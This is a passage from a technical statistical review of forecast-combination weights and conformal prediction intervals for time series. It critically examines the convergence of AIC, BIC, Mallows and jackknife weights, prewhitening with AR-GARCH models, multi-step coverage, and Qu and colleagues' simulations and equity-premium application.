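The tail version also needs a rate of convergence, which ergodicity does not guarantee. Qu and colleagues obtain an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ by assuming that, for some $r>2$, $E\|x_ix_i^\top\|^r$ and $E\|x_iY_i\|^r$ are finite and the strong mixing coefficients fall faster than $\tau^{-2r/(r-2)}$. Taking $r=4$ requires eight finite moments of the predictors and coefficients that fall faster than $\tau^{-4}$, while $r=3$ requires only six moments but decay faster than $\tau^{-6}$. All the $1/\sqrt n$ rates below require these conditions, which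 are stricter than coverage needs. For example, if the autocorrelations of an ergodic normal series fall like $\tau^{-0.4}$, the error of its sample mean is of order $n^{-0.2}$, which still shrinks faster than $1/\log n$, the rate the theorem requires when predictors are normal.

In 1969 Bates and Granger proposed weights proportional to $1/\hat\sigma_m^2$, where $\hat\sigma_m^2$ is model $m$'s estimated error variance. These weights depend smoothly on the variances, so they converge whenever the variances converge to positive limits, even if some of those limits are equal. If one of two models has an error variance 2 per cent larger than the other's, its weight tends to 0.495.

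### Regression of outcomes on forecasts (1984)

Granger and Ramanathan proposed regressing the outcomes on the models' forecasts and using the coefficients as weights. With the fitted forecasts in the columns of a matrix $\hat F$, and with $f_i$ the vector of limiting forecasts,

$$\hat w=(\hat F^\top\hat F)^{-1}\hat F^\top y\ \longrightarrow\ w_0=\big(E[f_if_i^\top]\big)^{-1}E[f_iY_i].$$

The error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ if the matrix $E[f_if_i^\top]$ is invertible. With different forecasts, both weights converge to 1. The combined forecast is then $A_t+B_t$, which weights that sum to one cannot produce.

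Convergence can fail when the limiting forecasts are collinear. Qu and colleagues give nested models with useless extra predictors as the typical example, but the weights in that example are constant. In the sample, the largest model's residuals are uncorrelated with all its predictors and therefore with the forecasts of every smaller model, so the regression gives the largest model a weight of 1 and the others 0 at every sample size.

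Their application to 414 house prices in Taipei shows the same effect. It averages 63 models, one of which contains all the predictors. Regression weights gave the same average width as this largest model alone, for both 95 per cent intervals (31.57) and 90 per cent intervals (23.65). In simulations with nested models and 100 observations, regression weights gave wider intervals and somewhat lower coverage than the other methods. The paper leaves this result for further investigation, but the same effect probably explains it, since the method was effectively using a single model with 16 coefficients.

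The weights do fail to settle in the earlier inflation example, where two models share one useful predictor and each adds a different useless one. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the squared t-statistics of the useless predictors. Solving the regression shows that in large samples the first model's weight is close to

$$\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}.$$

If the errors are independent with constant variance and the predictors are unrelated and useless, this ratio has a U-shaped distribution for any series length. It is below 0.1 or above 0.9 in about 41 per cent of samples.

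*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) shows that regression weights are unique if the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat F^\top\hat F/n$ is positive. In the inflation example, this eigenvalue is positive in every sample but shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the weights are unique in every sample but never converge.

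### Smoothed AIC and BIC (1997)

Buckland, Burnham and Augustin based weights on information criteria, which add a penalty for the number of coefficients $p_m$ to a measure of fit. With $N=n+1$ observations in the augmented sample,

$$\hat w_m=\frac{\exp(-IC_m/2)}{\sum_s\exp(-IC_s/2)},\qquad AIC_m=N\log\hat\sigma_m^2+2p_m,\qquad BIC_m=N\log\hat\sigma_m^2+p_m\log N.$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *On the asymptotic distribution of model averaging based on information criterion*, call weighting by information criterion probably the most widely used frequentist scheme. It works for any model with a likelihood. For models of equal size, the weights are proportional to $(\hat\sigma_m^2)^{-N/2}$, whereas Bates and Granger's weights use the power $-1$. Because the size of the exponent grows with the sample, even a small difference in fit eventually puts nearly all the weight on the best-fitting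 model.

Suppose the estimated error variances of two models with the same number of parameters differ by 2 per cent. The AIC gap is then $n\log1.02$, which is 3.96 with 200 observations. The worse model's weight is $e^{-1.98}/(1+e^{-1.98})$, or about 0.12. With 1,000 observations and the same difference, the weight is about 0.00005.

If a single model has the smallest long-run error variance, its weight converges to 1. Qu and colleagues give $e^{-n\Delta_m/2}$ as the rate at which the other weights shrink, and define $\Delta_m$ as the gap in the Kullback–Leibler information criterion, a measure of distance from the true distribution. That gap is half the gap in log error variance, which is what $\Delta_m$ has to be for the formula to match the example.

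The stated rate also leaves out sampling noise, because its derivation treats the random part of the AIC gap as bounded. That part grows like $\sqrt n$ when two models forecast differently. Suppose the long-run error variances differ by 2 per cent and the errors are normal, serially independent and correlated 0.95 across models. With 200 observations, the gap has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 8.8, so the worse model gets the larger weight in about a third of samples. The share falls to about one in six with 1,000 observations and to fewer than one in a thousand with 10,000. The weights do eventually converge at an exponential rate, but this may barely show with a few hundred observations.

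Ties prevent convergence altogether. In the case of a useless predictor, let $\lambda$ be the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much the extra predictor improves the fit. The larger model's AIC weight is

$$\frac{e^{(\lambda-2)/2}}{1+e^{(\lambda-2)/2}}.$$

The weight is 0.27 if $\lambda=0$ and 0.72 if $\lambda=3.84$. When the errors are independent with constant variance, $\lambda$ exceeds 3.84 in 5 per cent of samples. The distribution of $\lambda$ does not narrow as the sample grows, so the weight stays random.

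BIC replaces the 2 in this formula with $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. At $\lambda=3.84$, the larger model's weight is 0.33 with 200 observations, 0.18 with 1,000 and 0.06 with 10,000. If the larger model adds $d$ useless predictors, its weight shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$.

Qu and colleagues state more generally that BIC weights concentrate on the smallest of the tied models. That holds for nested models, but *Bayes factor consistency* (2016) notes that BIC is generally not consistent for choosing among non-nested ones. The case of different forecasts shows why. The difference between the two models' BICs has mean zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3n}$, or 55 with 1,000 observations. In about 87 per cent of samples one model gets more than 99 per cent of the weight, and it is equally likely to be either model. Adding a useless predictor to one of them would raise its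 BIC by only 6.9, and it would still have the lower BIC in about 45 per cent of samples.

### Effects that shrink with the sample (2003)

According to *Bootstrap Model Averaging* (2024), Hjort and Claeskens were the first to work out the large-sample distribution of averaged estimators. They assumed that the uncertain coefficients have the form $\delta/\sqrt n$, which keeps them hard to distinguish from zero at every sample size. AIC weights then remain random even though the extra predictor is useful. For example, if its t-statistic is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, the larger model's weight lies between 0.47 and 0.93 in the middle half of samples.

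Wang and colleagues repeat Raftery and Zheng's criticism that the local setting is unrealistic because real coefficients do not shrink as the sample grows, so they keep the coefficients fixed. The local setting still describes a single sample well when a predictor's t-statistic is about 2, which is common in economics.

The distribution of the weights depends on $\delta$, which forecasters generally cannot estimate consistently. *The distribution of model averaging estimators and an impossibility result* studies this problem for two nested linear models. Conformal intervals avoid it because they use the distribution of the forecast errors, not of the weights.

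### The Mallows criterion (2007)

Hansen chose the weights jointly, by minimising

$$C(w)=\|y-\hat Fw\|^2+2\hat\sigma^2\sum_m w_mp_m$$

over weights that are non-negative and sum to one, a set known as the simplex. The second term is a penalty for size, with $\hat\sigma^2$ usually taken from the largest model. *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight* (2025) notes that the usual defence of the simplex is that it makes the forecast less variable.

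As the sample grows, the squared errors outweigh the penalty, and the criterion per observation approaches

$$L(w)=E\Big[\Big(Y_i-\sum_m w_mf_i^{(m)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

If $L$ has a unique minimiser on the simplex, the weights converge to it with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. In the case where the two forecasts differ, $L(w)=1+w^2+(1-w)^2$, so both weights converge to one half. AIC and BIC choose almost at random between these same two models.

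Mallows weights concentrate on the best model only if no mixture of the models has a smaller error variance. Qu and colleagues require only that one model have the smallest error variance, which is not enough. In the 2 per cent example with errors correlated 0.95, the weights still converge, but the worse model's weight converges to 0.40 instead of 0, and the mixture's error variance is 1.6 per cent below that of the better model.

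With a useless predictor, $L$ is flat, because both models have the same limiting forecast. Minimising $C(w)$ directly gives the larger model a weight of

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac1F\Big),$$

where $F$ is the useless predictor's squared t-statistic, which nearly equals $\lambda$. With independent errors of constant variance, this weight is zero in 68 per cent of samples, and it is 0.74 when $F=3.84$. It matches a result that Xu and Zhang (2024), in *On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging*, review for nested models: Mallows averaging gives over-fitted models positive weight with a probability that does not vanish.

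Replacing the penalty factor 2 with $\log n$ solves this problem. The weight becomes $1-\log n/(2F)$ or zero, whichever is larger. It is positive in about 10 per cent of samples with 200 observations and 6 per cent with 1,000, and this probability tends to zero as the sample grows. Xu and Zhang show that these stable weights are still not the best for each sample. In their example, the weights that minimise the actual loss put all the weight on the correct model in only half of samples. In the rest, a little weight on a model that is too small offsets some of the estimation error.

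### Jackknife averaging (2012)

Hansen and Racine replaced each fitted forecast with one from a regression that omits that observation, and minimised

$$CV(w)=\|y-\bar Fw\|^2,$$

where $\bar F$ holds the leave-one-out forecasts. For least squares, a leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ measures the observation's influence on its own fitted value. The $h_i$ of a model sum to $p_m$. Expanding the squares therefore gives approximately the Mallows criterion when the error variance is constant. If it is not, the jackknife adjusts the penalty automatically.

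If $L$ has a unique minimiser on the simplex, the weights again converge to it at rate $1/\sqrt n$. Qu and colleagues explain that this rate follows from two facts: the leave-one-out criterion is close to $L$ for all weights at once, and $L$ is curved around its minimum. If $L$ has several minimisers, the weights approach the set of minimisers but may keep moving within it.

### When unstable weights matter

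The table gives the large-sample weights in the two test cases.

| Method | Different forecasts | Combined error variance | Larger model's weight with a useless predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | ½ and ½ | 1.5 | ½ |
| Inverse error variance | ½ and ½ | 1.5 | ½ |
| Regression | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothed AIC | all on one, by chance | 2 | random, at least 0.27 |
| Smoothed BIC | all on one, by chance | 2 | 0 |
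| Mallows and jackknife | ½ and ½ | 1.5 | random, often 0 |

When a predictor is useless, randomness in the weights hardly affects the combined forecast. Suppose $F=3.84$ and the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean. With 200 observations, the two models' forecasts differ by 0.14 standard deviations of the error, so a weight of 0.72 moves the combined forecast by 0.10 standard deviations. With 1,000 observations, the same weight moves it by 0.04. As in the inflation example, the combined forecast converges fast enough for the theorem to apply if the predictors' tails are thin.

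Qu and colleagues leave three cases for future work or without a full answer: AIC weights when several models tie for the smallest error variance, and Mallows and jackknife weights when $L$ has several minimisers. Their own condition on combined forecasts settles the Mallows and jackknife cases. Let $w^*$ be any minimiser of $L$ on the simplex. Because $L$ is quadratic and no small step from $w^*$ within the simplex can reduce it,

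$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_m(w_m-w_m^*)f_i^{(m)}\Big)^2\Big]\le L(w)-L(w^*)$$

for all other weights $w$ on the simplex. If $w$ is also a minimiser, the right-hand side is zero, so the two combined forecasts are identical. The estimated weights bring $L$ to within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its minimum, so the combined forecast is within order $n^{-1/4}$ of its limit. This is fast enough for the theorem, given a fixed number of models, the mixing conditions above and predictors with thin tails.

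Forecasters can stabilise the weights themselves by adding a penalty on their squares. Zhu and Zou (2023), in *Stability and L2-penalty in Model Averaging*, prove that such a method is stable even without restricting the weights to the simplex. Among weights that fit equally well, the penalty favours the most even. To have this effect when a predictor is useless, the penalty must grow with the sample, but more slowly than the number of observations. Bounding the weights does not stabilise them, since AIC weights always lie on the simplex and still fluctuate.

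Ties between models that forecast differently remain an open case under AIC or BIC weights. These methods score each model separately, so they do not find the better mixture, and the combined forecast switches between $A_t$ and $B_t$ from sample to sample. The theorem does not apply, but coverage need not suffer. The observations in this example are i.i.d., so the rank argument guarantees at least 90 per cent coverage. For a series that mixes quickly, coverage should also be close to the target, because the model favoured depends largely on observations far in the past, which carry little information about the next error. The intervals are wider, however, with a 90 per cent half-width of about 2.33 whichever model is favoured, compared with 2.01 for equal or Mallows weights and 1.645 for regression weights.

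## Serial correlation in forecast errors and the width of intervals

When every model is wrong, the combined forecast's errors are usually somewhat serially correlated. In the earlier example with two one-lag models of a two-lag series, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.16. The coverage theorem for averaged forecasts still applies, but a forecaster who ranks these errors without using the correlation gets wider intervals than necessary. The coverage of those intervals also depends on the latest error, and estimating their width requires a longer history.

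### Width

Suppose a rule's errors follow an AR(1),

$$e_{t+1}=\rho e_t+\xi_{t+1},$$

where the shocks $\xi_t$ are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. The errors themselves have standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With a long history, the 90 per cent quantile of past absolute errors is therefore $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A forecaster who knows $\rho$ can add $\rho e_t$ to the forecast and use a half-width of only $1.645\,\sigma$. Both intervals cover 90 per cent of outcomes on average, but the unadjusted one is wider by a factor of

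$$\frac1{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

which is 1.15 for $\rho=0.5$ and 2.29 for $\rho=0.9$.

Weak correlation widens the intervals only slightly because the factor depends on $\rho^2$. In the two-model example, adding 0.16 times the latest error to the forecast would lower the standard deviation of the errors from 1.017 to 1.005, against a minimum of 1. Estimating $\rho$ adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of the forecast error, so the adjustment reduces that variance only if $\rho^2$ exceeds roughly $1/n$. With 200 observations, that means a correlation above about 0.07.

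### Coverage after a large error

Let $z$ be the latest error, measured in standard deviations of the errors. In the same units, the next error is normal with mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The unadjusted interval therefore covers the next outcome with probability

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{1.645-\rho z}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\frac{-1.645-\rho z}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $\rho=0.9$, this is almost 100 per cent after an error of zero, 96 per cent after an error of one standard deviation and 36 per cent after an error of two.

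Misses therefore come in runs. With $\rho=0.9$, the interval misses about 64 per cent of the time after a miss and 4 per cent of the time after a hit, although the overall miss rate is still 10 per cent. For someone who cares only about the total number of misses over many years, the only drawback is that the intervals are wider than they need to be. But someone who has to act just after a miss has an interval that will probably miss again.

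### Noise in the estimated quantile

These figures assume a history long enough to reveal the true quantile $q$ of the absolute errors. In a finite sample, the estimate $\hat q$ varies, and serial correlation makes it vary more. Let $I_t$ be 1 if the absolute error in period $t$ is at most $q$ and 0 otherwise. The long-run variance of these indicators is

$$\omega^2=\alpha(1-\alpha)+2\sum_{j=1}^\infty \mathrm{Cov}(I_0,I_j).$$

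If the strong mixing coefficients have a finite sum and the absolute errors have a positive, continuous density $f$ near $q$, then $\hat q$ is approximately normal in large samples, with mean $q$ and standard deviation $\omega/(f(q)\sqrt n)$. If the forecaster keeps using the resulting interval, its long-run coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about $\omega/\sqrt n$. The $n$ errors are worth

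$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\omega^2}$$

independent ones. The table gives this effective sample size for 200 normal AR(1) errors and a 90 per cent interval, along with the other two effects.

| $\rho$ | Width relative to adjusted interval | Coverage after a zero error | Coverage after an error of two standard deviations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 92% | 85% | 178 |
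| 0.5 | 1.15 | 94% | 77% | 140 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 99% | 53% | 60 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | over 99% | 36% | 30 |

For $\rho=0.9$, the long-run coverage of an interval based on 200 past errors has a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for independent errors. A sample mean would lose more precision, since a mean estimated from 200 such errors is only as precise as one from about 11 independent errors. The interval loses less because absolute errors are less persistent than signed ones.

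As with split conformal prediction, average coverage suffers much less from this noise than the coverage of a particular sample's interval.

### Prewhitening with an AR(1)-GARCH(1,1) model

Qu and colleagues use a small parametric model to remove serial correlation and changing variance from the errors before ranking them, a step called prewhitening. SPCI and KOWCPI instead estimate the distribution of the next error from similar stretches of past errors.

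For each candidate outcome, they take the residuals $\hat e_1,\dots,\hat e_{n+1}$ of the combined forecast from their basic algorithm and fit the model

$$\hat e_{i+1}=\delta+\rho\,\hat e_i+\sigma_i\eta_{i+1},\qquad \sigma_i^2=c+a\,\hat e_i^2+b\,\sigma_{i-1}^2$$

by maximum likelihood, treating $\eta_{i+1}$ as normal. The first equation is an AR(1) with a constant. The second is a GARCH(1,1) model, a standard description of financial volatility in which a large error raises the variance and the effect then fades. The standardised residuals are

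$$\hat\eta_{i+1}=\frac{\hat e_{i+1}-\hat\delta-\hat\rho\,\hat e_i}{\hat\sigma_i}.$$

The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, except that it ranks the absolute values of these residuals.

With $\delta=\rho=0$, $c=0.05$, $a=0.10$ and $b=0.85$, the variance equation gives a long-run variance of 1. If $\sigma_{i-1}=1$ and the next residual is 3, the variance rises to $0.05+0.90+0.85=1.8$, and the interval widens by 34 per cent. An interval of constant width would cover less than 80 per cent of outcomes in the following period. If the residual is 0 instead, the variance falls to 0.9 and the interval narrows by 5 per cent.

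In the split-sample version, the forecaster estimates everything on the first half of the series and the interval has a closed form:

$$\hat\mu(X_{n+1})+\hat\delta+\hat\rho\,\big(Y_n-\hat\mu(X_n)\big)\ \pm\ d\,\hat\sigma_n,$$

where $d$ is the usual quantile of the absolute standardised residuals in the second half. Suppose the models forecast 3.0, the latest outcome was 1.2 above its forecast, $\hat\rho=0.5$, $\hat\delta=0$, $\hat\sigma_n=0.8$ and $d=1.7$. The centre moves up to 3.6, and the interval runs from 2.24 to 4.96.

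### What prewhitening requires

Coverage can converge to $1-\alpha$ even if the AR(1)-GARCH(1,1) model is wrong, but the model's five estimated parameters must converge to constants, along with the model coefficients and weights. The density and sensitivity conditions of the coverage theorem must also hold for the standardised residuals. Qu and colleagues do not verify these conditions for this model because they consider doing so too cumbersome to be informative, and they rely on simulations instead.

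Their result for prewhitened intervals also drops the alternative condition, which lets the weights fluctuate as long as the combined forecast converges. The same proof would work if the standardised residuals converged to a stationary, ergodic sequence, but they do not state this version. It would be useful even when the errors have constant variance. In that case $a=0$, and every value of $b$ fits equally well with a matching $c$, so the estimates of $b$ and $c$ may never converge, although the estimated variance does.

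There is a smaller problem with the starting value. Qu and colleagues set $\sigma_0^2=c/(1-a-b)$ and describe it as the long-run variance. Because their variance equation uses the squared residual $\hat e_i^2$ rather than the squared shock, the long-run mean of $\sigma_i^2$ is actually

$$\frac{c}{1-b-a/(1-\rho^2)}$$

when $\delta=0$. With $a=0.10$, $b=0.85$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is three times their starting value. With $\rho=0.9$ the denominator is negative, so the model has no finite long-run variance even though $a+b<1$. The starting value itself matters little in long samples, since its influence shrinks by a factor of $b$ each period. Using the squared shock in the variance equation would avoid both problems.

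Prewhitening also loses the exact guarantee for exchangeable data, because each standardised residual depends on the one before it. For such data, Qu and colleagues instead divide each residual by a spread estimated from its own predictors.

### The simulation with persistent predictors (2025)

Qu and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated stock returns. Returns depend on infinitely many predictors, and the coefficient on the $j$-th is proportional to $j^{-3/2}$. Each predictor follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.953, and together they explain 20 per cent of the variance of returns. Shocks to the predictors are negatively correlated with shocks to returns, which is known to bias the estimated coefficients. The forecaster averages nested models, the smallest of which has two predictors.

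The simulations used 500 replications for each sample size, $n=100$ and $n=200$, and compared equal, regression, smoothed AIC, smoothed BIC, Mallows and jackknife weights. The target coverage was 90 per cent.

Coverage was close to or above the target at both sample sizes, and prewhitening made little difference to it. The disadvantage of regression weights was smaller with $n=200$ than with $n=100$. Splitting the sample and prewhitening each widened the intervals slightly. With 500 replications, the standard error of a coverage rate near 90 per cent is 1.3 percentage points, so the simulation could not have detected a shortfall of one point.

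The results are reassuring about small samples and persistent predictors, but they provide little evidence on the benefits of prewhitening. The return shocks are independent and have constant variance. Even in the smallest model, the omitted predictors explain less than 2 per cent of the error variance, and the correlation between neighbouring errors is below 0.05 at the limiting coefficients. There is almost no serial correlation for prewhitening to remove, so the experiment measures how much it worsens the intervals when it is not needed.

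The simulations also cannot have used exactly the design as printed. That design draws the coefficients linking predictor shocks to return shocks uniformly between −0.933 and 0, and assigns the remaining variance to an independent shock. With the stated standard deviations, about six predictors would use up all the variance on average, but the largest model has 15 predictors at $n=100$.

### Forecasting the equity premium

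The equity premium is the return on shares (here the S&P 500) minus the return on a safe asset (one-month US Treasury bills). Qu and colleagues took 20 monthly predictors from a 2024 study by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov and put each into its own regression, which gave 20 models to average. The data cover the 312 months from January 1996 to December 2021. They estimated everything on a window of 212 months, forecast the next month and moved the window forward, producing 100 forecasts.

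The table shows the full-sample 90 per cent intervals. Widths are in monthly returns, so 0.15 means 15 percentage points from end to end.

| Weights | Mean squared forecast error | Coverage, unadjusted | Width, unadjusted | Coverage, prewhitened | Width, prewhitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.0016 | 91% | 0.15 | 91% | 0.15 |
| Regression | 0.0020 | 91% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Smoothed AIC or BIC | 0.0020 | 91% | 0.14 | 91% | 0.15 |
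| Mallows | 0.0020 | 91% | 0.14 | 91% | 0.15 |
| Jackknife | 0.0019 | 91% | 0.14 | 91% | 0.15 |
| Random-walk benchmark | 0.0016 | 93% | 0.15 | 91% | 0.15 |

AIC and BIC give identical weights because all the models are the same size. The 95 per cent intervals had coverage between 94 and 96 per cent and average widths between 0.17 and 0.20, including the split-sample versions. Equal weights forecast better than estimated ones but no better than the random-walk benchmark.

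The coverage rates look excellent, but 100 forecasts cannot establish them precisely. If misses are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. A method with true coverage of 85 per cent would still cover at least 90 of 100 outcomes about one time in ten. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 900 months, or 75 years. Nor does the agreement between methods add much evidence, because they all forecast the same 100 months.

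Prewhitening seems to have changed very little. With equal weights, the prewhitened 90 per cent intervals had an average width of 0.15 and a standard deviation of only 0.003, or 2 per cent of the average, the same as the unadjusted ones. The forecast months run from September 2013 to December 2021 and include both the very calm markets of 2017 and the crash of March 2020, so the widths should have varied far more if they followed volatility. Qu and colleagues suggest that the moving window already provides some adjustment, but a window of nearly 18 years adjusts slowly. Average coverage cannot show whether that adjustment is adequate, and they do not report coverage separately for calm and turbulent months.

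Qu and colleagues dated the first version of their paper 6 October 2025 and a revision 21 October. The revision describes experiments with stochastic volatility as in progress, and these would be a better test of prewhitening. No later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

A different design gives clearer evidence for adjusting the width. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) simulated independent errors whose spread depended on two predictors. They weighted past errors by how similar their predictors were to the current ones. The resulting intervals had an average width of 4.19 and covered between 89 and 90 per cent of outcomes in each of four regions of predictor values. Adaptive conformal inference also covered 90 per cent overall, but its intervals were wider, averaging 4.65, and its coverage ranged from 71 per cent in the noisiest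 region to 99.5 per cent in the quietest.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

With forecasts more than one step ahead, errors are serially correlated even if the forecasts are as good as possible. For an AR(1) with known coefficient $\rho$, the best forecast of $Y_{t+h}$ from period $t$ is $\rho^hY_t$, and its error is

$$e_{t+h|t}=\varepsilon_{t+h}+\rho\,\varepsilon_{t+h-1}+\dots+\rho^{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

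The error in the forecast made one period later shares all but one of these shocks. For $h=2$, neighbouring errors have correlation $\rho/(1+\rho^2)$, which is 0.49 when $\rho=0.8$. Errors $h$ or more periods apart share no shocks and are uncorrelated, so the $h$-step errors form a moving average of order $h-1$. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, extend this result to nonlinear and nonstationary autoregressions, where it holds approximately, with a remainder that depends on how curved the regression function is.

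Unlike the AR(1) errors at the start of this section, these errors do not help to predict the next one. In period $t$, the latest $h$-step error the forecaster has seen comes from the forecast made in period $t-h$. It contains shocks up to period $t$, whereas the error to be covered contains only later ones. If the forecasts are optimal and the shocks independent, no adjustment based on past errors can narrow the interval. But correlation at lag $h$ or beyond means that the forecasts can be improved. Prewhitening would then have to use the error of the forecast made $h$ periods ago, since the errors of more recent forecasts are still unknown.

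Overlapping errors make the quantile noisier. For a random walk forecast ten steps ahead, neighbouring errors have correlation 0.9, and 200 of them estimate a 90 per cent interval about as precisely as 41 independent errors would. Keeping only every tenth error would leave 20, so it is better to keep them all.

The forecaster also has fewer scores at longer horizons, because a forecast made in period $j$ provides a score only from period $j+h$ on, as *conformalForecast* (2026), a description of an R package, explains. This delay is a problem for adaptive conformal inference, which updates its working level after every hit or miss. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024) adapts the method to errors that arrive $h$ periods late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) compares the delay with how long dependence in the errors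 takes to fade, and finds that the ratio of the two strongly explains performance when errors follow an AR(1) process. With $\rho=0.9$, the correlation between the latest known error and the next one is 0.81 for a two-period delay and 0.12 for a 20-period delay.

Another solution is to split the forecasts into $h$ streams, each containing every $h$-th forecast, so that each outcome is known before the next forecast in its stream. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) does this when monitoring the coverage of competing models. It has to divide the permitted error probability among the streams.

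### Correcting intervals as errors arrive

Wang and Hyndman calibrate the upper and lower ends of the interval separately at each horizon. Each threshold rises after a miss and falls after a hit, with a further correction for accumulated misses and a forecast of the next error. For each end, the share of misses among $n$ evaluated forecasts differs from its target by at most

$$\frac{c\,g(n)+h}{n},$$

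where $c$ and the slowly growing function $g$ depend on how strongly the method corrects accumulated misses. The delay contributes $h/n$, or 1.2 percentage points for 1,000 forecasts twelve steps ahead. Like that of adaptive conformal inference, the guarantee needs no stationarity but concerns only long-run frequencies.

Their preferred version, AcMCP, is meant to exploit the correlation between multi-step errors. It forecasts the $h$-step error by averaging the predictions of a moving-average model of order $h-1$ and a regression on predicted errors at shorter horizons. But values of a moving average of order $h-1$ are uncorrelated when they are $h$ or more steps apart, so its forecast $h$ steps ahead is its mean. The regression takes its inputs from forecasts of the same kind. The term should therefore act mainly as a correction for bias.

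Their simulation of a stationary two-lag autoregression is consistent with this interpretation, since the intervals with and without the term mostly overlapped. The term did help with daily electricity demand in Victoria, Australia, where it narrowed the intervals at longer horizons with little change in coverage.

In the same simulation, AcMCP's coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90 per cent target at one, two and three steps. Its average widths were 3.55, 4.68 and 4.86. If the shocks are normal, the ideal widths are 3.29, 4.21 and 4.24, so the intervals were 8 to 15 per cent too wide. They were too wide because AcMCP constantly corrects its intervals, even though this series does not drift. On monthly restaurant spending, which does trend upwards, AcMCP covered 89 per cent of outcomes eleven months ahead, compared with 86 per cent for adaptive conformal inference with a step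 size tuned on the test data, but AcMCP's intervals were 43 per cent wider on average.

### Covering a whole path

If intervals have 90 per cent coverage at each horizon, the path can fall outside at least one of them much more often than 10 per cent of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide $\alpha$ by the number of horizons. For ten horizons, each interval then needs 99 per cent coverage, which requires at least 99 past scores.

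He and Yang instead calibrate a single score for the whole path. They divide the squared error at each horizon by a recent average of squared errors at that horizon, then average these ratios over all $H$ horizons. The prediction set contains every path whose score is below a quantile estimated from past periods with similar predictors. The set is an ellipsoid, so it does not directly give a range for each date.

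Their theory covers a single stationary series whose β-mixing coefficients fall at least as fast as $\tau^{-p}$ for some $p>2$. If the forecasting rule uses the last $L$ observations and the scaling averages $M$ squared errors, each score depends on a stretch of $D+1$ observations, with $D=M+L+2H-2$. Of the $N$ observations, $n=N-D$ yield usable scores. With $d$ predictors and a suitable amount of smoothing, the difference between actual and target coverage is at most of order

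$$n^{-\zeta/(2\zeta+d)}+\sqrt{D/n},$$

where $\zeta\le1$ measures how smoothly the score distribution changes with the predictors. The first term is the cost of adapting to the predictors, and the second comes from overlap between scores. With $N=5{,}000$, $L=100$, $M=50$ and $H=10$, the second term is about 0.19 before an unknown constant, so the result gives a rate rather than a usable margin.

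The same expression bounds the probability that the outcome falls in one of the estimated and ideal sets but not the other. He and Yang prove that no calibration method can improve on this rate for every scoring rule with span $D$. Some rules with the same span are much easier to calibrate, however, because the difficulty depends on how strongly older observations affect the score. The overlap has a smaller effect on average coverage, where Barber and Pananjady's bound on the loss for one-step forecasts is of order $L/n$.

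## Why leaving out one observation can fail, and leaving out a window (2026)

The jackknife is most attractive for short series, because it uses the whole sample without refitting the model for every candidate outcome. But its theory was developed for i.i.d. data, and in 2026 Jiang and colleagues showed that it can fail badly on time series, even when the dependence lasts only a step or two. They fix this by leaving out a window of observations instead of a single observation.

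### Deletion stability with independent data

A fitting method has deletion stability if removing one training observation hardly changes the forecast at a new point. Barber and colleagues measure this with two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$, such that for every $i\le n$

$$P\big(|\hat\mu(X_{n+1})-\hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1})|\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\nu.$$

If the data are i.i.d. and the fit is symmetric, jackknife intervals widened by $\varepsilon$ at each end have coverage of at least $1-\alpha-2\sqrt\nu$.

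To see where the square root comes from, suppose the forecaster knew all $n+1$ outcomes and left out each point in turn, fitting the rule to the other $n$. The resulting $n+1$ errors are exchangeable, so the rank argument applies to them, and the last is the forecaster's actual error. The real leave-one-out fits differ only in that they also lack the new point. Because the data are exchangeable, removing the new point affects the forecast for an old point just as removing an old point affects the forecast for the new one. On average, then, at most a share $\nu$ of the past errors change by more than $\varepsilon$. By Markov's inequality, the share exceeds $\sqrt\nu$ with probability at most $\sqrt\nu$. The coverage guarantee therefore drops by $\sqrt\nu$ twice, once for the shift in ranks and once for the chance that the share exceeds $\sqrt\nu$.

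The widening usually matters little. If the density of the outcome given the predictors is at most $c$, widening adds at most $2\varepsilon c$ to coverage, so the coverage guarantee for the original interval is lower by at most that amount.

A nearest-neighbour forecast averages the outcomes of the $k$ most similar past cases. Removing an observation changes the forecast only if that observation is one of the $k$ neighbours, which has probability $k/n$. So $\varepsilon=0$ and $\nu=k/n$ whatever the distribution of the data, and the interval needs no widening. With two neighbours and 200 observations, a nominal 90 per cent interval is guaranteed at least 70 per cent coverage.

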